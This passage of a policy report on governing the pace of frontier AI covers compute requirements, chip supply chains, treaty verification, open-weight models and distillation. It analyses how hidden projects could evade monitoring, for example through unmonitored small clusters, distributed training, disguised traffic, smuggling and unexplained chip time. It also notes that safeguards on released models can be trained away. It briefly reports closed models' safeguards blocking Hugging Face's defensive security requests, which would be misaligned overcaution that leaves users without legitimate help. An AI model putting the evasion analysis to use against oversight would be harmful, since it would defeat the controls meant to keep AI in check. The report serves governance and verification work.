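Ferguson suspects that the leading companies want rules that will keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, the co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, shares this suspicion. He argues in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" must not write the rules for such an important technology. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

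A slowdown that binds only its members should help outsiders, since they can use the time to catch up. Competition is in danger when the leading companies also shape the law or control something that others need. Nvidia's signature on the White House Accord is one reason to watch for this, because a pact that included the main supplier of AI chips could deny chips to newcomers. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small firms would not face compliance costs until they became serious rivals. Competition would be safer still if officials wrote the standards and any company could join on the same terms.

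Supporters of company agreements reply that nothing else is fast enough. "Unfortunately, passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly," Amodei wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants companies to set standards voluntarily while legislators work. METR's staff were inside Anthropic about a month after his essay, and OpenAI had signed with its assessors a month later. By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention still lacked the required ratifications two years after it opened for signature.

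Amodei also thinks that good practices spread without formal agreement, which he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practices. Altman's quick promise to copy the evaluators fits this account. But the companies were also under other pressure. California sued OpenAI in the same week that it announced its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, which he considers a bad trade if even the best current practices are inadequate.

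The quick results so far have been inspections and short delays that each company chose for itself. No group of companies has agreed on a common limit to the pace of development, the kind of agreement for which antitrust law and foreign competition matter most. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar therefore want legislation now. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote in response to Amodei's second essay, according to Common Dreams.

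Amodei also wants legislation, and his own figures suggest why a company's promise may not be enough. He proposes a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, while Anthropic, acting alone, is trying out a 14-day wait.

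## Could a group outside the agreement build it?

If a developer decided to ignore every licence, contract and pledge, how far it could get would depend on whether it could obtain the resources needed to train a frontier model, above all chips.

### What a frontier model takes

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run whose size outsiders have been able to estimate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The leading companies rarely disclose the compute behind their newest models, and some later runs have probably been larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year.

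An H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. If a well-run cluster achieves half that speed, about 21,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 training run in nine months. The chips would cost about $660 million at 2025 prices. With their servers and cooling, they would draw about 30 megawatts, as much as 24,000 American homes.

The leading developers have far more chips than that. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

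| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

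A final training run uses only a small part of such a budget. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the Grok 4 run would cost about $280 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's planned spending for 2026. OpenAI uses roughly half its compute to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that most of its research compute in 2024 went into experiments. Researchers have to try many ideas to find the ones worth using at full scale, so an outsider who can copy those ideas needs far less compute than one who has to rediscover them. Copying still takes skilled people, and the leading companies employ only a few thousand of them.

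### Where the chips come from

Designers such as Nvidia send their plans to a chip factory, usually one owned by TSMC in Taiwan. The factory prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, then joins the processors to high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A secret project that lost access to any of these suppliers would find it very hard to make competitive chips of its own. New semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*.

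Governments could therefore watch a small number of factories and record where each new chip goes. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this would be much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. A treaty would need a special arrangement for Taiwan, though, because most states don't recognise it and it cannot join most treaties.

China is also building its own supply chain. Epoch AI reported in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's Ascend chips and has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Horinger's capacity is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in about two months at the efficiency assumed above.

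Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Inspecting those five companies would cover most of it.

Even extremely thorough inspections would miss a lot of computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the 3.5 million H100-equivalents they had at the end of the year were the same share, the world total was very roughly 12 to 18 million. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of that would still miss at least 120,000 H100-equivalents.

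### What sixteen chips can do

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP and forbids those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s deliver 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. The table compares a cluster of that size with Colossus 2, which has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, on the generous assumption that a single run could use the whole site as efficiently.

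| Size of run | Sixteen H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 1 week | 7 seconds |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 11 minutes |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 years | 4 days |

Even the two-year run is longer than a sensible developer would choose. Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months are usually a mistake, since a developer who waits for better chips and methods can finish sooner. In nine months, sixteen H100s would perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the Grok 4 run.

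These times shrink as methods improve. A common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold in four years, and the two-year run would take nine days.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. In October, Tadepalli (2026) found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates from different sources still differed by an order of magnitude.

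| Yearly fall in compute needed | The two-year run, four years later | When sixteen H100s could match Grok 4 in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 45 days | Late 2035 |
| Threefold | 9 days | Early 2032 |
| Tenfold | 1.7 hours | Mid-2028 |
| Fiftyfold | 10 seconds | Mid-2027 |

The compute needed to train a useful model can't keep falling indefinitely at a rate that researchers measured over a few years, so there is no reason to expect sixteen chips to train one in ten seconds. The fastest measured rates may also be overestimates. One way to measure progress is to find the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given test score and track how quickly that minimum falls. Each trend line then depends on only a few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version of this method can produce an estimated improvement of 5¹² times a year, or about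 240 million.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses this method. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, including Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next company to reach the same level could then use far less compute without having discovered much. An outsider trying to catch up would also need far less, so the objection is less reassuring for a treaty than it looks. Grok 4 may also have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, in which case the dates in the table are too late.

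### Would methods keep improving under a treaty?

Ho's tenfold figure comes from a period when the industry was spending more every year and training ever-larger models. He doubts that new algorithms alone could explain it. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models are not that different in design.

He thinks much of the gain came from better data, including text written by stronger models. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using about 3% of the training compute. A treaty that stopped companies from training stronger models would also stop the supply of better models to distill from, although the existing ones would remain.

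Some methods also help more as training runs get larger. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that most of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute came from switching to the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. Ten years of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The study's trend implies a factor of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP, though Ho notes that its experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and results above that are extrapolated.

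Small groups could still share in much of the progress. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²³ FLOP in ten weeks, so even a cluster that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored would be big enough to benefit from the transformer. Scale matters more for finding the next method like it, because a researcher with little compute may test a good idea at a size where it barely helps.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that compute and software improved together over the whole record, so some of what looks like better software may have depended on having more chips. If a treaty limited both training and research, methods would therefore probably improve more slowly than tenfold a year, perhaps nearer the low end of Ho's range. A treaty that limited only training would leave thousands of researchers free to publish techniques that outsiders could use.

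### Signs that the barrier is weakening

Large training runs have usually taken place in one building because the chips constantly exchange results over very fast cables. Newer methods let groups of chips work independently for longer and send less data, so several distant sites can train one model over the internet. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on these methods.

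The largest run of this kind with published details in early 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Scattered participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the Grok 4 run.

A thousandth of the computing power used at the frontier is still enough to cause problems for the draft agreement. If 26 groups each bought a cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to escape monitoring, they would spend about $13 million in total. Working together, and losing no time in communication, they could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in nine months, ten times the limit. Repeating the Grok 4 run in the same time would take about 1,300 clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted size, or asking internet providers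 to look for suspicious traffic, but he acknowledges that a competent group might disguise its traffic.

Smuggling gives outsiders another way around the barrier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At 2025 prices, the difference would pay for about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it isn't proof, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. A single project with 100,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two months, but any smuggled chips are more likely spread among many buyers with a few thousand each.

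#### Improvements after training

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, connecting it to software tools or giving it restricted data. Goemans, Altman and colleagues give several examples in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026). A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers let it use more compute to answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In other research, specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

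These gains take little compute compared with training, and a limit on training compute does not prevent them. But longer reasoning did little for earlier models, and a group needs a good model to start with.

#### AI that does AI research

Globaia reports that METR, the evaluator with staff inside Anthropic, estimated in November that the pace of AI progress there had roughly doubled. METR added that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If AI systems take over most research, a treaty's limits on human researchers will achieve much less. An outsider who obtained such a system might no longer need many experts.

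Tadepalli asks whether automated research could keep accelerating without any more chips or people. In his model it does so only if two conditions hold:

*λη*/*β* > 1 and *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1.

Here *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much of any extra research effort is useful when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. A 1% improvement in AI technology raises the amount of research each chip can do by *η*% and reduces by *μ*% the share of tasks that only humans can do. *σ* measures how easily more work on one task can make up for too little work on another.

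Both conditions are necessary. Unless each chip does more research, AI that can do more kinds of it just spreads the same chips over more tasks, and any tasks that still need humans slow the whole process. Tadepalli estimates the first ratio at 1.07 and the second at 3.45, both with wide margins of error, and both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations.

Neither condition depends on the number of chips, so in principle a small group could start the same acceleration as a large company, only more slowly. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need to run experiments and train each new AI model, which is what a small group most lacks.

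A group with little compute could progress far more slowly than a large AI company. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the pace of AI development, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the rate of progress at a given capability. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in total at the end of 2025. On that assumption, a group with sixteen H100s would progress about 330 times more slowly than a company that put that much compute into research, if both had equally capable models to help them. A secret project with 100,000 H100s would be only about four times slower than the company.

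### Does the widening gap protect anyone?

The leading companies are advancing faster than anyone with a fixed supply of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that they progress about elevenfold a year, by multiplying 1.5-fold growth from cheaper computing, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better algorithms. A group that never bought another chip would gain only from the better algorithms. After four years, the leaders' total gain would be about 200 times the group's.

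That gap matters if the danger comes from whoever is ahead, for example because the leader can use its AI to defend against weaker ones. It offers little protection if any model above a certain level of capability is dangerous, because higher spending by the leaders doesn't raise that level, and the group still reaches it, though later than they do.

A treaty that halted progress at the frontier would also stop the gap between leading developers and outsiders from widening. Outsiders would be trying to reach a fixed level of capability, with methods that were still improving and whatever chips they could get. Controls on chip sales would then matter more than before, since they would determine whether an outsider had sixteen chips or 100,000.

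### How governments might find a hidden project

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. A covert site may be hard to recognise, and a cheat can use distributed training to split the work among several smaller ones. Inspectors could begin with simple methods, such as counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave.

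New chips could also report their locations. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer would show that the chip was near the server. The chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place, so the chips would need strong protection against tampering. The method does little to locate the millions of chips already in use, unless engineers add a second processor to them.

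| Method | What it can find | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips in any number | Chips sold earlier or smuggled |
| Satellite images and power use | Sites drawing tens of megawatts | Small sites, and chips inside large factories or military bases |
| Checking chip time at declared sites | Forbidden runs on known chips | Very large sites, where a small error hides a big run |
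| Monitoring internet traffic | Training spread over many sites | Disguised traffic, or a single site |
| Informants and whistleblowers | Projects with hundreds of staff | A few loyal people |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses public information, including satellite images and permits, to locate 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Spy agencies have better images and can intercept communications. But few of the 86 sites' owners were trying to hide them, and a government could hide a 30-megawatt cluster inside an aluminium smelter that uses ten times as much electricity. Sixteen H100s need roughly 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

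Operators can also hide forbidden work in known data centres. Inspectors could ask for a record of what every chip did, then rerun some of the jobs to check it. If the records for a site with 100,000 H100s leave 1% of chip time unexplained, that is the work of 1,000 chips, enough to complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. At a site with 1,000 chips, the same 1% error would take more than three years to add up to one such run. Scher and Thiergart therefore like the idea of restricting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might communicate freely with each other but send out only enough data to answer users' questions, which would be far too little for training a large model with other groups.

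A secret project also needs people, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers without anyone noticing because there are so few. Regular interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers would make secrecy even harder, at least in countries where researchers feel safe enough to talk. Both methods become less useful as AI does more of the work. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that most of the technical methods they described needed years of development.

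### Three kinds of outsider

A large company could build a frontier model but could not hide the attempt, and a new gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. If the company moved to a state outside the treaty, it would need tens of thousands of chips to repeat the Grok 4 training run, and far more to keep up with the companies that had stayed behind. A treaty can therefore restrain a large company if its host state enforces the treaty, or if the countries that make chips refuse to supply a host state that won't.

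A covert project with a state's backing is the most serious threat. A government could gather smuggled or domestically made chips, put them in military buildings that inspectors aren't allowed to enter, and order its researchers to keep quiet. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in two months, though it would need more time for experiments. Other governments would have a fair chance of discovering the project through informants or missing chips, but they could not count on finding it in time. Tracking chips would still limit the project's size, but nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so the limit might not be low enough to prevent one.

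A small group cannot build a frontier model from scratch today. With sixteen H100s, it could train a model as capable as Grok 4 by mid-2028 on Ho's best guess, or by late 2035 if training methods become only twice as efficient each year. By then, the best models, whether held secretly or lawfully, might be far more capable. A treaty could delay the group by restricting research and by lowering the limit on training compute as methods improved. But if efficiency rose tenfold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁰ within four years to keep the same capability out of reach, and a single H100 can perform 10²⁰ FLOP in little more than a day. Long before then, the group could download a model that someone else had paid to train.

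## What open-weight models and distillation change

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone with enough chips could then skip the cost of training and run a model that scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A model's weights are stored as a file. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Once thousands of people have copied the file, the developer cannot find every copy, let alone delete them all.

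The June order against Fable 5 worked because every customer used the model through services that Anthropic could switch off. If China's government ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's own service would stop, but copies that people had already downloaded would keep working.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses most of its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer can no longer reliably monitor use, ban abusers or repair a broken safeguard. The main protection left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and people who have the weights can often train that away cheaply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that only one skilled team has to do this, because it can then publish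 the altered model for people who could never have made it themselves. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer also called Zhipu.

The most durable protection seems to be removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues find that this survives later retraining much better than safeguards added at the end of training. But a user can still give the model the missing information, and researchers don't yet know which texts produce which abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet say how effective any of these safeguards will be.

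### How far behind the open models are

By the latest measurement, the best open model is about three months behind the best closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models of different ages on a common scale. For each open model, he counted the days from when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no one had published a better open model. Kimi scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

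The gap between open and closed models looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, scored at the level the best closed models had reached more than half a year earlier.

| Measurement | Skills tested | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
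| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |

These figures probably understate how far open models are behind the frontier, because they leave out models that companies have built but not released. Many tests are also public, so a developer may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

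Chinese companies make nearly all the best open models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, lists Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron as rare American exceptions. Amazon later added another, Ergo, whose weights it released on 1 December. Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure.

None of these companies has to keep publishing model weights. Meta, once the best-known American supplier of open models, has kept its recent Muse Spark closed. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. RedMonk finds that developers generally wait longer than they used to between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

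### What attackers do with open models

Criminals and hostile states already use open-weight models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Their methods were familiar, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The Centre thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

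In an earlier assessment, the National Cyber Security Centre had called it almost certain that most threat groups would focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source models rather than building their own.

Open models are cheap partly because anyone can run them without paying the developer. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long run with Claude Opus 4.5 cost roughly $85. The open model GLM-5.2 got equally far for an estimated $46, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, did less well but cost $1.19. No one defended the simulated network, so these results don't show that the same models could break into a well-protected company.

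Researchers have also produced working attacks on real software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks on six of its releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

The strongest closed models are still much better at exploiting software flaws. When the British and American AI institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models, according to The Decoder. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping. AISI regards the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The gap is four to seven months, which is not long for a hospital or a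 water company to fix its systems.

A ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent this misuse, because attackers can do a lot of harm with the models they already have. Limits on releasing more capable models would help.

### From a downloaded model to superintelligence

To build a superintelligence from a downloaded model, a group would have to improve it far beyond what its original developer could achieve. The download gives the group the results of an expensive training run, but usually not the training data, the code, or records of failed experiments.

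Downloading an open model also covers a shrinking share of the cost of developing an advanced one. Developers first pre-train a model on huge amounts of text, then post-train it with examples, tasks and rewards so that it reasons and acts well. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training used 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 7% by late 2026. Post-training is projected to rise from about 5% to 55% over the same period. A group that starts from an open model inherits both kinds of training up to the day of release. To go further, it has to pay for more post-training and find specialised data for it, which even Chinese AI companies still have to buy.

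Memory is another obstacle. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes 13 of them. The 16-chip cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could therefore run such a model. Training every parameter by standard methods takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which for the same model means 200 H100s. A small group could instead use lighter methods that adjust only a few parameters. These methods are good enough for removing safeguards or teaching a narrow skill, but nobody has shown that they could turn an ordinary model into a superintelligence. Barnett's proposal to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters would make both running and retraining large models harder.

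If a released model could do most AI research by itself, a non-state group using it would need far fewer experts, but it would still need the chips.

If a treaty stopped the leading companies, outsiders could continue from the best open model already released. Each stronger open model released before the treaty takes effect would give them a better starting point, so governments have a reason to agree on release rules before they can agree on a halt.

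Nobody knows how much further outsiders would have to go, or whether more post-training of today's models would ever be enough. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely than closed release. Z.AI has an interest in that conclusion, and today's models provide little evidence about one that could improve itself.

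### Distillation

A developer can also distill a rival's model without its weights, by sending it a large number of questions and training on the answers. The rival may have spent heavily on trial and error to make its model solve a kind of problem, and the developer can get worked examples for the price of a subscription. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers commonly distill their own models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

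On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. They also described which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms.

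Even ten billion tokens would be less than 1% of the text used to train Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers built over the internet. If distillation explains much of China's progress, it must be because a few good examples improve a model as much as a great deal of ordinary text.

The Associated Press (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and that China rejected the accusations the next day. In April, the Chinese embassy called a similar White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials also defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

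Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. An American official said the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dario Amodei thinks it can bring China within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

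The next few months may provide better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that American companies increasingly obscure their models' reasoning, which makes it harder to copy. It cites an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months, from between three and six. But the United States also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and Z.AI has reportedly delayed releases as a result. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the loss of distillation and how much to the shortage of chips.

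### Would limits on the leaders slow their followers?

A treaty that stopped the leading developers would leave their followers with no better models to distill. It could therefore slow a developer in a state outside the treaty, even without any law or inspection there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading companies gain 12 points of capability a year. A follower three months behind keeps pace with their help, but would gain only 4 points a year alone. If a treaty stops the leaders, the follower catches up after three months and then slows to 4 points a year. Three years into the treaty, it is 11 points past the level where the leaders stopped. Without the treaty, it would have been 33 points past. If the follower could gain 10 points a year alone, it would be 27.5 points past, and the treaty would have slowed it very little.

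How much a treaty could achieve depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distilling American models. If they rely on it heavily, as some people think, a halt in the United States should slow China more than if distillation is one factor among several, as others say.

In either case the follower overtakes the leaders after three months. That is tolerable if the follower is a small company with few chips, but an American government would not accept it from China. China would therefore have to be a party to the treaty, and the indirect effect would matter mainly for developers in countries with less computing power.

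The leaders could also limit access to their existing models. This would make it harder for followers to distill those models, but it would also take them away from ordinary customers abroad.

### The dispute over restricting open models

In July 2026, American officials responded to Kimi K3, an earlier version of Moonshot's model, by suggesting sanctions or a ban on American companies using Chinese models. K3 had come closer to the leading American models than many people had expected, and the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make it, according to The Next Web.

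On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other organisations published a letter defending open models, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed the next day, and @IT reports that 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. The signatories argued that open weights let small companies and universities use advanced AI, encourage competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models as good as the attackers', and that a wide community would find and fix weaknesses that a closed company might miss. They also defended distillation as legitimate and wanted the law to deal separately with its unlawful uses.

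Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them, or stop China from secretly training a powerful model for its army, which worried him more. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

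Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But they disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and that can be tested.

In cybersecurity, open models can help both defenders and attackers. When Hugging Face was attacked, it first tried closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it defended itself with one of Z.AI's open GLM models. The Firefox experiment showed that attackers can use an open model to exploit a weakness before the fix reaches users. Amodei expects biology to favour attackers more than cybersecurity does, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than sending out a software update. RedMonk notes the counterargument that making a biological weapon is much harder in practice than attacking software.

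*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a different case against restriction, arguing that it moves risky activity to places where nobody can watch it and leaves poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power of the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Most other countries cannot train a frontier model, but a university or health ministry can download a smaller one, adapt it to a local language and keep its data at home.

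Gomes's argument that restriction harms poorer countries is stronger than his argument that it displaces risk. His evidence for displacement comes mostly from smuggled chips and from employees who use forbidden chatbots at work. It shows that people evade controls, but not that limiting the release of a dangerous model would leave the world less safe. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would still allow most of the small models he values.

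He would rather build controls into new chips, which could report large training runs and confirm periodically that their owners were following the rules. An international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would oversee the system. Older chips would remain outside the system for years. He also warns that governments could misuse the controls to suppress research or competitors.

### What states could agree about releases

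A treaty could reach the few companies that decide whether to publish the most capable models, even though it could not reach everyone who downloads a model. Nearly all of these companies are in China or the United States, and each currently decides by its own standards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

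States could begin by requiring tests before release. Amodei thinks such tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He believes it might, because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. Tests for an open-weight model would need to be stricter than for a closed one. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring what a well-resourced group could make the model do after removing its safeguards, since somebody will probably try to remove them.

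States would then have to decide what to do with the results. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers could publish green models in full, would restrict yellow ones or release them in stages, and would withhold red ones. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August, citing the risk of misuse. Security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Epoch AI's researchers still used the model against Firefox two months later. Testing and delay gave defenders some time, but only an agreed limit on capability would have kept the weights private.

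Negotiators would find that limit hard to set. One common approach is to assess how much danger a new model adds to that from models and tools already available. This avoids pointless restrictions, but the added danger will often be small because the previous open model was only slightly weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a large one. A fixed limit would prevent that, though a government would be tempted to set it just above its own companies' latest models.

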